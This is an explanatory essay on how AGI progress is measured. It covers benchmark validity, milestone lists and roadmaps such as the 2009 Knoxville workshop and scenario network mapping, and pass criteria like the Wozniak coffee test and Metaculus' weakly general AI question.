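Milestones of the form "an AI does X for the first time" are especially vulnerable, because one fluke is enough to meet them. As early as the 1960s, people claimed that programs had passed the Turing test, mainly because the judges were unqualified. Similarly, an AI could meet the milestone "an AI makes an unsupervised contribution to open-source software" by finding a spelling mistake in a project's documentation and submitting a correction that the maintainer accepts. Doing that without help would be a real achievement, but it wouldn't show that the AI could do general software engineering.

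To fix this milestone, testers could take a random sample of the open requests on many software projects and require the AI to resolve a certain percentage of them. This would prevent the AI from picking the easiest request or passing with a single lucky success. The percentage would have to be well below 100, since some requests are unclear and some maintainers don't accept unsolicited work. Maintainers might also treat a contribution differently if they knew that an AI had written it. According to the essay, testers could ask maintainers beforehand for permission to send a limited number of AI contributions, and identify those contributions only after the maintainers had accepted or rejected them.

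The essay also proposes milestones for new theorems and scientific discoveries. It excludes results that a journal published for the novelty of their AI author, results that looked unusually easy for an AI, and results from special-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. One publishable result that met these conditions would be modest evidence of creativity, and a growing number across several fields would be stronger evidence. The exclusions make the milestones more meaningful but less clear, since someone has to decide why a journal accepted a paper.

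### Gaps in a long list

A list of good items can still leave out something essential. Suppose engineers measure a robot's athletic ability by counting the Olympic sports in which it matches human champions. After mastering downhill skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming, the robot could seem close to completing the list without having learned any team or contact sport. The engineers would learn more from testing it on basketball than on four more individual sports.

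The essay's remedy is to start with the abilities that AI systems seem to lack and write items that require them. In 2023 it listed four: long-term memory, iterative exploration (trying something, checking it and revising it), creativity, and robust reasoning. Such a list goes out of date quickly. By 2026 there were benchmarks built around revision. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) describes one, Asuka-Bench, in which a coding agent does a web-development task, receives feedback from tests in a browser and then improves its work.

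Items can also overlap more than their names suggest. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models no more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did, which is evidence against treating reasoning and knowledge as clearly separate abilities. A list with ten reasoning items and ten knowledge items may therefore test far fewer distinct abilities than it seems to.

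This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. The rankings may look alike because developers improve both whenever they build a better model, and a future system could still be good at one and bad at the other. Desai and colleagues also used only tasks that a model completes in a single turn, so the result may not apply to long projects.

### One program or many

Even a list without gaps faces what might be called the "big switch statement" objection. In programming, a switch statement checks which of several cases applies and runs the code for that case. A company could pass a 50-item list by writing 50 narrow programs and a switch that sends each item to the right one. The combined system would be useless for a 51st item.

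Well-known AI systems of the early 2010s were narrow programs of this kind. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but its engineers would have had to reprogram much of it before it could work in insurance or a call centre. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task. One of their requirements for an AGI is that programmers should not have to reprogram it for new tasks, though it may change its own structure to any extent.

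The literal version of the objection does not apply to general-purpose models. GPT-4 took the bar exam, the law school admission test and several school exams without a separate program for each. Its results were uneven, and OpenAI put it between the 8th and 22nd percentile on an English literature exam.

Checking that a single model did everything isn't enough, because a weaker version of the objection still applies. Developers who know the list can train one model on thousands of tasks that resemble its 50 items. That model contains no switch, but it might handle a 51st item no better than the 50 programs would.

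Tools complicate this further. The imagined system that downloads a chess engine shows a fairly general ability if the model found a suitable program for an unfamiliar problem by itself. But if engineers connected the engine to the model because chess was on the list, they have just added a special case.

A better check is to keep some items secret until the developers have finished the system, then give every item to that same system. Adams and colleagues suggest this for a video-game competition, where the AI would have to learn games its developers hadn't known about. Some newer benchmarks do the first part of this. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, draws on 41 code repositories, of which only 11 are public. But the secret tasks also test programming,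 so they can't show how a system would do at a different kind of work.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Benchmark designers also have to choose items that represent a broader ability, and the review by Bean and colleagues gives a detailed picture of how they do it. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. The 29 expert reviewers then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Among other things, they found that:

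- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones.
- 12.3% took all their items from data that happened to be readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are approximate. For the 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

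Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and consider it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. So whether an item is a proxy depends on what someone claims it shows.

Missing definitions are still a problem in newer benchmarks. Berndt and colleagues examined nine coding benchmarks that companies had used to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One came with too little information to analyse. Of the other eight, only two included an explicit statement of the ability they were meant to measure. Seven used a pass rate, the share of tasks the system completed acceptably. A high pass rate can be evidence that a system can write working code from a description,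 but it doesn't establish that the system can design software, review other people's code or maintain a large program. The study is preliminary, and Berndt and colleagues don't claim that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ, a test of social bias, may measure reasoning ability instead. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks. A high BBQ score would therefore be a poor choice of item for a milestone such as "the system is free of social bias".

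In the same study, benchmarks that used a language model as the judge also tended to rank models similarly, even when the benchmarks covered different subjects. This could become a bigger problem because scoring by language models is becoming more common. Wang mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated tests for language models. The share that used language models for scoring rose from 25.8% in the first eight months of 2024 to 40.3% in the same months of 2026.

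The share of tests in which the system acts and receives feedback also rose, from 9.5% to 28.2%. Such tests are more like real work, but about 95% of the papers in each period still used a fixed set of tasks or starting points. Wang used a language model to classify the papers and checked whether a sample of them belonged in the collection, but not whether the model had described their designs correctly. Because those descriptions weren't checked, the large changes are more trustworthy than the small ones.

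### The cost of real-world tasks

The usual alternative to proxy tasks is real tasks that someone would pay for, but these are slow and expensive to run. To find out whether an AI can keep track of a project for six months, testers need six months and a team of people willing to work with it, and they would have to repeat the test for every new model. Testers also have to give the AI some freedom to act in the world, where it could commit fraud or break into computers.

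Realistic tasks take a lot of work to write, which can limit their number and make a benchmark's score less precise. People wrote the 113 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE from scratch, whereas SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks drawn from existing software projects. If the tasks were random samples and a system passed half of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way with 113 tasks and about 2 with 1,865.

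Real tasks also change as AI improves. Suppose that 60 of every 100 software requests are easy and 40 are hard, and that an AI can resolve 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. It scores 58%. Programmers then use it to clear most of the easy requests, so a new sample contains 10 easy ones and 90 hard ones. A better AI that resolves 90% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones would score only 27% on this sample, so someone comparing only the scores would think that AI had got worse.

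The same thing would happen with a milestone based on freelance jobs, because customers would stop posting the jobs that AI could do for them. Testers could instead watch for AI replacing people in an occupation. But employers are slow to replace staff, so this evidence would come late. It could also come too early, if an overenthusiastic chief executive replaced people with a system that couldn't do their work. And the occupation itself would change as AI took over parts of it.

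Testers could keep the difficulty constant by saving a sample of today's software requests and using it for years. But they couldn't keep the maintainers who would have judged the solutions, so they would need another way to score them. Meanwhile, programmers would resolve many of the same requests in their normal work, and their solutions could end up in the next model's training data.

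## Order and dependence: what turns a list into a roadmap

Even a list of well-chosen milestones doesn't show how far away the end point is unless researchers know which items depend on which others. Planners in some industries know this well. In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice name the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chipmakers, as one of the organizations that have successfully used roadmaps to align an industry's goals.

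Chips were a convenient subject for a roadmap because chipmakers were already making them, so they knew their starting point, and they agreed on the goal of fitting more transistors in the same space at a lower cost. To print finer circuits, a factory needs light sources, lenses and light-sensitive coatings that all work at the smaller size. Different companies make these, and with a shared roadmap each company can see what the others will need and when.

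### What one pass says about the distance left

The laundry robot needs the work of two teams, one on folding and one on washing machines, and its roadmap is small enough to draw as a graph:

fold flat → handle crumpled → **whole chore** ← run washing machines

Suppose folding takes one year of work, crumpled garments four, washing machines two, and putting everything together one. Each team starts as soon as its prerequisites are finished. The time until a step is done is its own work plus the longest wait among its unfinished prerequisites. The whole chore therefore takes 1 + max(1 + 4, 2) = 6 years.

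Arrows can also mark alternative routes. If either of the two branches were enough, the shorter wait would count instead of the longer one, and the chore would be 1 + min(1 + 4, 2) = 3 years away.

| Steps passed | Steps left | Years left if both branches are needed | Years left if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Fold flat | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Run washing machines | 3 | 6 | 1 |
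| Fold flat, handle crumpled | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fold flat, run washing machines | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| All except the whole chore | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both branches are needed, passing the washing-machine step doesn't bring the end point any closer, because the company still has to wait for the team working on crumpled clothes. If either branch is enough, passing that step cuts the remaining time from three years to one. Someone who only counts passes can't tell these cases apart. The last two steps can also take three years or five, depending on which two they are.

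A laundry robot obviously needs both branches, but researchers disagree about whether AGI needs both, how long each step will take, and whether some steps are necessary at all.

### The Knoxville workshop

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap. Ben Goertzel, one of the organizers, later wrote that they had wanted to measure progress along "an agreed upon path" to human-level AGI (quoted in Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019, *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, where HLAI means human-level artificial intelligence). Only 13 experts took part, and the organizers had picked them all because human-level AI was their main research focus. The resulting 2012 paper has twelve authors, including Adams at IBM Research, academics, and people at small AI companies.

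A technology roadmap typically leads from a known starting point to a desired result, and Adams and colleagues say that at first they had neither. They settled on a target fairly easily, using Nilsson's employment test as a practical version of it. The starting point was harder because each approach to AGI assumed a different one. They eventually took both from child development, so their roadmap ran from birth to adulthood.

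This gave Adams and colleagues a path that everyone could recognize, but it is the path that children follow. They point out that the chess program Deep Blue lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. It's hard to say where such a program would be between birth and adulthood.

The group took its requirements, with small changes, from a 2010 paper by John Laird and Robert Wray. Eight describe the environment, the tasks and the agent. For example, the environment has to be complex and changing, other agents have to affect how well the system does, and the system has to exist over a long period with limited computing resources. The group added that the environment must be open, so that the system can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events. Another 12 requirements describe the system's internal design, such as holding beliefs that don't depend on what it currently perceives, and learning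 continuously.

Laird and Wray also warned that a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing what it already does. This applies to every milestone list. In the laundry example, the company might have one robot that folds clothes and another that runs washing machines, but no way to build a single robot that does both. The final step in the graph, combining the skills, could easily take ten years instead of one.

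**The landscape.** To place milestones between birth and adulthood, the group drew a grid from two theories of child development. One axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described four stages:

- sensorimotor (birth to 2 years), when infants learn to perceive, reach and move
- preoperational (2 to 6), when they begin to use language and mental images
- concrete operational (6 to adolescence), when they master basic logic and arithmetic
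- formal operational (from adolescence), when they can reason about hypothetical events

The other axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasized the social side of development. It begins with "internalization", in which children first think out loud and then silently. The next is the "zone of proximal development", the things a child can do only with help. The last is "tools of intellectual adaptation", such as books and calculators, which a child inherits from a culture.

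The second axis is weaker than the first because Adams and colleagues introduce Vygotsky's three ideas as concepts but then treat them as successive stages, even though they can overlap. For example, a child can get help from a parent and use a picture book in the same afternoon.

Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of competency: perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (using a body), reasoning, communication, learning, modelling oneself and others, emotion, building and creation, and dealing with quantities. Each has several parts. Memory, for instance, includes working memory and memory of past events. They call the list intuitive and don't claim it is complete. They wanted it mainly to keep test designers from choosing only the tasks that suit their test environment.

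They then suggested tasks for particular competencies. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In another, a teacher moves a robot's body into a position, and the robot has to stand up normally and then return to that position by itself.

### Seven scenarios, or six

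The group called its milestones scenarios. Each scenario combines a set of tasks with an environment and rules for how the machine interacts with it. The paper's abstract mentions seven scenarios, but only six have their own headings. Gruetzemacher and Paradice count Nilsson's employment test as the seventh, which fits the paper's final diagram, where the test appears in the top corner.

| Scenario | What the machine has to do | Level of development, as Gruetzemacher and Paradice read the map |
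|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn a wide range of games, including some its developers didn't know about | All levels |
| Preschool learning | Play, build and talk in a real or virtual preschool | Lower middle |
| Story or scene comprehension | Retell a story in another form, such as a film, or describe a film in words | Lower middle to high |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass its tests | Middle to high |
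| School learning | Take part in a real high-school class | Middle to high, with more use of tools |
| Wozniak coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | High, but short of full human level |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs that people do for pay | Highest |

If that count is right, the seventh milestone is the end point, and only six come before it. Adams and colleagues also note that the coffee test is a special case of the employment test, so the two overlap by design.

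Several scenarios are more demanding than their names suggest. In the video-game scenario, the machine gets only the picture, the sound and the controller, not the game's internal state. Testers would record how long the machine took to learn as well as its score. The reading scenario begins with picture books, whose pictures may convey most of the story, and ends with judging a text's purpose, fairness and accuracy.

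In the school scenario, the machine appears as an avatar on a big screen in a real classroom. Testers would judge its schoolwork, its approach to problems and its social behaviour, partly through surveys of the other students. They might also measure whether its presence affected how much those students learned.

The school scenario, however, doesn't require the machine to see or hear. Hidden human staff may do the speech recognition and describe the scene in symbols. Adams and colleagues allowed this shortcut so that researchers could work on higher abilities without waiting for the lower ones. As a result, a machine could pass a scenario far along the map while lacking abilities that infants have, so passing wouldn't show that it had completed the earlier steps.

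### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak said in a 2007 interview that he doubted there would ever be a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test with fairly exact terms:

- The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or apartment. It has to ring or knock, explain itself and wait for an invitation to enter.
- The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI.
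- The robot finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room.
- It may ask questions, and has to ask some, but nobody may help it physically.

The suggested tasks also cover less obvious problems. The robot must avoid bumping into pets and react properly if it has knocked on the wrong door or isn't welcome. It should know that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

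Adams and colleagues think most 10-year-olds could pass the test in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They think the main difficulty for a robot is combining many abilities, since it has to discover which problems it faces before it can solve them. They also think cheating would be extremely hard, because the only reasonably economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

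That last claim depends on what counts as economical. A rich company might collect recordings from thousands of kitchens and train a robot only to make coffee. The robot would pass the test but might still be unable to make toast. People made a similar mistake about chess, although a stranger's kitchen is much less predictable than a chessboard. A tester could reduce the risk by letting the householder ask for one other simple chore after the coffee.

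### Why the competencies have no order

The group discussed putting the 14 competencies in order but decided against it, because different approaches to AGI pursued them in very different orders. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that perception and movement should come before language and reasoning. Researchers who built systems on logic more naturally started with language and reasoning and added perception later. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp, and Adams and colleagues wanted all of them to cooperate. For the same reason, they doubted that a competition could cover the whole roadmap, since its organizers would have to decide which tasks came first.

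This is a good argument against telling researchers what to work on first, but some abilities may still depend on others. A logic researcher and a roboticist can start with different problems and still agree that making coffee in an unfamiliar house requires both vision and planning, so the group could have included that dependency without taking sides.

Where the two camps disagree about which milestones depend on which, the map could have shown both versions. Instead, it places each scenario by how much cognitive development it requires, with no routes between them. Adams and colleagues call the result an initial roadmap, but it is closer to a milestone list laid out on a grid. They suggest a rough measure of progress, the share of competency areas that a system covers, but without marked dependencies it can't show how much of the remaining work must wait for other work to be finished.

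### How people judged the result

According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who draw on two books by Goertzel, the organizers were disappointed by how hard it was to get agreement on much, because participants tended to favour roadmaps that suited their own research. They concluded that reaching human-level AI was like climbing a mountain with many paths to the top, where it's hard to tell from below which is easiest.

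Goertzel later co-wrote a roadmap that didn't need that kind of agreement. *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) proposes developing a single AGI architecture on six kinds of application at once, including video games, mobile robots, genomics and theorem proving. Goertzel and Yu thought this could be finished in a decade or less, which would have meant by 2024. It's much easier to say what depends on what when there is only one architecture, but the roadmap is then useful only to people who believe in that architecture.

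Gruetzemacher and Paradice reviewed the Knoxville map ten years after the workshop. They wrote that AI advances in video games called 43.75% of it into question as a measure of what was left to do, and that advances in language models raised the total to arguably more than 50%. The 43.75% seems to come from areas on the diagram. Video-game learning takes up a large area because games range from *Pong* to complex three-dimensional shooters, so progress on games counts heavily. They add that it would be extreme to treat these numbers as realistic indicators of progress towards human-level AI, and equally extreme to dismiss them entirely.

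Gruetzemacher and Paradice judge the map more favorably in their other paper. They say it had proved a much better guide to progress than forecasts had, though they admit that the amount of true progress on its scenarios was debatable. Even an unordered list can be useful if researchers keep returning to its items, as they did with games and reading.

### Scenario network mapping

Gruetzemacher and Paradice blame the Knoxville result largely on the method. In their view, ordinary technology roadmapping fails for human-level AI because researchers are trying to create an artificial mind. They note that nobody had mapped the field as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. They propose scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed in 2005 for organizations planning under uncertainty. List's method typically handles 30 to 50 possible futures and shows how they connect, while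 traditional scenario planning usually compares two to eight.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted the method for AGI. They recommend 15 to 20 experts, and at least 10 so that the group is diverse. The experts meet for four sessions, which can fit into two days:

1. **Present (about 3 hours).** The experts identify the technologies that produced the current state of AI and vote on the most important recent milestones. For each one they draw an "event tree", with the milestone in the middle, the things that led to it on the left and its consequences on the right.
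2. **Future (about 5 hours).** They describe different visions of how AGI might arrive. One group then works forward from current technologies while another works backward from the visions.
3. **Connections (about 5 hours).** They join the event trees with coloured ribbon, merge or remove the less important parts, and look for gaps. Small groups then make new event trees to fill the gaps.
4. **Milestones (about 3 hours).** They settle the final links between technologies, then attach milestones to the paths and vote on which to keep.

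The result is a graph with one layer for technologies and one for milestones. Experts can break any point into smaller parts if they need more detail. The technology layer is the main improvement over Knoxville because it gives a reason for the order of the milestones. If two milestones both depend on better long-term memory, for example, a reader can see that one breakthrough might lead to both. Passing both would then be weaker evidence of broad progress than passing two milestones that need separate breakthroughs.

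The method also deals with the disagreement that troubled the workshop, since a roboticist and a logic researcher can each add a path. But voting brings back some of the problem. At several points, participants place stickers on the items they consider important, and the facilitator helps the group remove unpopular ones. If only two experts out of 20 believe in a path, it may disappear from the map, even if it is the one that would have worked. The remaining arrows are still expert opinions, which nobody can check until someone builds the technologies.

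Nobody seems to have produced a full map of this kind with leading AGI experts. Gruetzemacher and Paradice held one development workshop with early-career researchers and used it to refine the procedure. A large majority of participants found it very valuable, but that only shows they liked the experience. Their paper ends with a call for experts to take part in a real workshop.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), Gruetzemacher developed and demonstrated two new scenario-mapping techniques as part of a larger forecasting framework. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda from the same year, still lists mapping future AI capabilities as an open question. It calls his work extensive but says that little work on the topic is publicly known.

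### Roadmaps that kept an order

Other researchers committed to an order, at least for systems they planned to build themselves. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) describes a simulated "kindergarten" where a machine, called the Learner, learns through language. A scripted Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards, and the Learner moves around a simple world by typing commands.

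The Learner begins by repeating single characters and then words. Next it learns what commands such as "turn left" do, and combines them to carry out orders such as "find an apple". Later the Teacher gives only a goal, such as bringing back food, and the Learner has to work out the steps. It also learns to ask for directions, and eventually to read ordinary text so it can look things up on the internet.

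Each level requires skills from earlier ones, but the tasks within a level can come in any order. Mikolov and colleagues don't think anyone could fix a complete order in advance, because how difficult a task is depends on the learner. They would let the machine go through a group of related tasks several times and find its own best sequence. They also hope for a "snow-balling" effect, in which later tasks need much less teaching because the machine can combine what it already knows. If that happened, the time between milestones would shrink, and anyone who assumed equal intervals would overestimate the time left.

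This roadmap avoids the Knoxville problem because its designers choose the starting point. Their machine begins with no knowledge, so they don't have to fit several existing approaches onto one path. But the order may hold only for their machine, since language models learned to read without first learning to fetch an apple. Mikolov and colleagues mention that their machine, once it could read, could also learn word meanings from statistical patterns in large amounts of text. Language models started with such text, and by 2019 they could do elementary reading comprehension tasks without special training for each one, as Gruetzemacher and Paradice report.

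That doesn't refute the whole plan, because Mikolov and colleagues wanted a machine that could learn new things from a few examples, as people do, and a model that reads well after training on an enormous amount of text may not have that ability. But their roadmap is less complete in its later stages. Gruetzemacher and Paradice point out that it lacks concrete proposals for some of the hardest parts, including long-term memory.

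GoodAI, a company in Prague, had its own ordered plan and also wanted to compare other groups' plans. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, Rosa and Feyereisl describe GoodAI's roadmap as two partially ordered lists of skills, one for those that engineers build in and one for those that the system learns. In a partially ordered list, some skills must come before others, while some pairs have no fixed order, as with folding and washing machines. Rosa and Feyereisl also want each solution to build on earlier ones, so they consider even chess an open problem, because the programs that play it well don't reuse simpler skills.

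Rosa and Feyereisl proposed an AI Roadmap Institute that would translate different groups' roadmaps into a common vocabulary and show where they agree, where they disagree and which stages still need research. As a sample, they compared GoodAI's "School for AI" with CommAI-env, an environment based on the proposal by Mikolov and colleagues. Both use lessons of increasing difficulty, but the machine sees a visual world in GoodAI's version, while in CommAI-env it gets only messages. Rosa and Feyereisl suspect that tasks are harder to rank by difficulty in a language-only world.

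GoodAI then used CommAI-env for the first round of a public competition. Entrants had to build a system that used old skills to learn new ones faster. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, the jury selected no winner and split the second prize of $7,000 among four finalists. The round directly tested whether entrants could build a machine that learns step by step, and none did, although a small competition can't show that the approach is wrong.

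The institute later turned to other questions. The second round, in 2018, was a call for ways to avoid a dangerous race between AI developers. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) maps three hypothetical scenarios for the development of AGI. GoodAI also changed its own plan. Its *Roadmap* describes the 2017 version as an ordered list of skills on the way to human-level intelligence, while the version for 2021 and 2022 concentrates on four research areas, including learning to learn.

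### The 2009 scenarios since the workshop

Machines have made a lot of progress on the subjects of the Knoxville scenarios, but that isn't the same as meeting the scenarios. For video games, Gruetzemacher and Paradice cite results including AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that mastered the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The video-game scenario explicitly isn't about mastering any single game. A tester would have to give one system many games that its developers had never seen and record how quickly it learned each one.

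Reading and school have similar gaps. The language models of 2019 handled only text, so they couldn't have read the picture books at the start of the curriculum. Many later models also accept images, so someone could now put one through the whole curriculum. School exams such as those GPT-4 took in 2023 cover only part of the school scenario, which also tests how a machine learns from a textbook over time and how it gets along with a class.

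The preschool scenario's question about Sam and the ball can be asked in writing, so a system could answer it without a body or a preschool. The task in which a robot has to remember a body position can't be converted to writing. Passing the virtual version of the scenario would therefore be weak evidence that a system could pass the physical one.

The public evidence on household robots is discouraging for the coffee test. A remote operator, like the one who controls the home robot Neo, would defeat the purpose of the test because a person would be doing the seeing and planning. A robot that could pass may still exist, but to be convincing, the claim would have to show it working without an operator in an unfamiliar kitchen, in the home of someone uninvolved with the robot.

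| Scenario | Notable result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Mastery of *StarCraft II* by 2019 | Learning many unfamiliar games with one system |
| Reading | Elementary comprehension by 2019 | Picture books, and the rest of the curriculum |
| School | GPT-4's exam results in 2023 | Learning and working with others in a class |
| Coffee test | Home robots that attempt chores under human control | Doing the task without an operator |

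These results don't meet any of the scenarios as written, but they show that the order in which children develop was a poor guide to how language models would progress. Reading is higher on the map than preschool, yet language models could do elementary reading tasks without first learning to handle blocks or play with a ball.

The map placed the coffee test better. Ten-year-olds can make coffee and are only at Piaget's third stage, but the map puts the test near the top, above abilities that most people acquire later. This departure from the order of child development seems to reflect how hard the task would be for a robot. Arrows from vision, handling and conversation to the coffee test would have let later readers check which of those abilities was holding robots back.

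## Pass conditions: how one item is judged met

The laundry criterion requires 18 successes in 20 unfamiliar homes, but it doesn't limit how often the company may take the test. If the robot's true success rate is 80% and the results in each home are independent, it has about a 21% chance of passing a single test by luck. If the company may run the test five times and report the best result, that chance rises to about 68%.

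### What a complete criterion fixes

A complete acceptance criterion has to settle seven things. "AI that can discuss strategy with a human and add value" is an item from "Road to AGI", a public list by the programmer Manuel Aráoz, and its wording settles none of them. A complete version might look like this:

| Part | What it settles | The item, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| System | What is on trial? | One version of one model, which the developer can't change once the trial begins |
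| Help and budget | What may it use? | Web search and the business's own accounts, three hours of conversation and $50 of computing per owner, and no human adviser |
| Human baseline | Compared with whom? | Owners who spend the same three hours planning without the AI |
| Attempts and reliability | How often may it try, and how well must it do? | One trial with 200 small-business owners, a random half of whom use the AI. Their plans must score higher on average, by a margin too large to put down to chance |
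| Evidence | What can outsiders check? | The testers publish their method beforehand and every plan, score and conversation afterwards |
| Judges | Who decides? | Five experienced lenders who don't know which owners used the AI and who have no ties to its developer |
| Date | By when? | The trial has to end by 31 December 2027 |

The new version is longer and narrower. "Discuss strategy" now means helping small businesses write plans, and "add value" means impressing lenders, who may like plans that later fail. Waiting to see which businesses made money would be a more direct test, but it would take years. The new version makes these choices visible, so critics could dispute any of them.

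Developers and critics often argue about how much help and what budget a model should get. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organization's standard harness (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9% with another harness. Whether it met a milestone of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore depend on which harness the milestone allowed.

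*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post in which a forecaster scores earlier predictions, has a good example of a short criterion that limits the help a model can get. The post gives an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The AI may not be specially trained for the game, and its harness may not give it more guidance than one that already existed. The criterion still needs a measured baseline for the ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, but it's hard to say how good that is without knowing how many steps a ten-year-old takes.

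### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

One of the most detailed criteria in wide use belongs to a forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). An early version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lacked the word "weakly" but had the same four tests. To count, a system has to:

- pass, reliably, a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, from a former annual contest for chatbots
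- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college admission test, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages
- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that common sense can resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to work out that "it" is the trophy.

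Metaculus describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, although by definition three quarters of the students who take the SAT score below its 75th percentile. The early version also limited the system's training data to fewer than ten SAT exams, but Metaculus later dropped that limit. It would have been hard to enforce, because old exams are all over the internet and developers rarely publish everything they train on. Without it, though, a good score is weaker evidence of mathematical ability. Similarly, the Atari condition limits hours of play but doesn't stop a model from reading walkthroughs of the game beforehand.

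A single "unified" system has to meet all four conditions. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. Metaculus added this requirement to exclude the "big switch statement", a bundle of specialized programs.

People easily overlook the requirement that a single system meet every condition. In March 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick posted a tally of the conditions, which Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarizes. It credits GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. The entry for GPT-3 is doubtful, since its published score on Winogrande, the robust version that Metaculus suggests, was well below 90%. Even if every entry is right, the three passes belong to three different models. A newer model might well pass all three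 tests, but someone would have to check.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a forum post from May 2023, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one, and a judge can keep asking about any weak point a bot has. In the finals of the now-defunct contest, four judges each questioned one bot and one human at a time for 25 minutes, so each bot faced 100 minutes of questions over four rounds. To win silver, it had to fool half of the judges. Fooling an untrained person in a chat of a few minutes is much easier.

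The post also points out that even a bot that imitated a person perfectly would sometimes lose by chance. If the judges can only guess, each has a 50% chance of mistaking the bot for the human. The chance that at least two of the four do so is 11/16, so the bot would fail about 31% of the time. It's unclear what the condition means by passing such a contest "reliably".

The bot may also have to hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, who made the chatbot that won the lesser bronze medal in 2018, wrote that a bot that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem human. A system could therefore fail this condition by being too capable, which is odd in a milestone for general intelligence.

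The Loebner Prize contest last ran with judges in 2018, was held once more in a different format in 2019, and then stopped. A smaller Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), depended on the contest itself and closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". The weakly general AI question can still be judged because it only requires a test "of the type" that would win, which anyone could recreate. Metaculus' administrators have said they take this to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. The SAT condition can also still be tested because the old paper exams remain usable, although the College Board has replaced them with a digital exam.

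The forecasting question can stay open even if a system could already meet its conditions, because no developer has much reason to organize a Loebner-style contest or spend 100 hours on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In forum discussions, some readers call the conditions extremely weak and think existing models may have met all of them except the Turing test. Others reply that the question is about these particular tests, not AGI, and wonder how many forecasters have read the detailed conditions.

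Traders had the same argument on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet no because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and unified-system requirements. The market added a condition that industry experts agree the milestone has been achieved. Another trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased.

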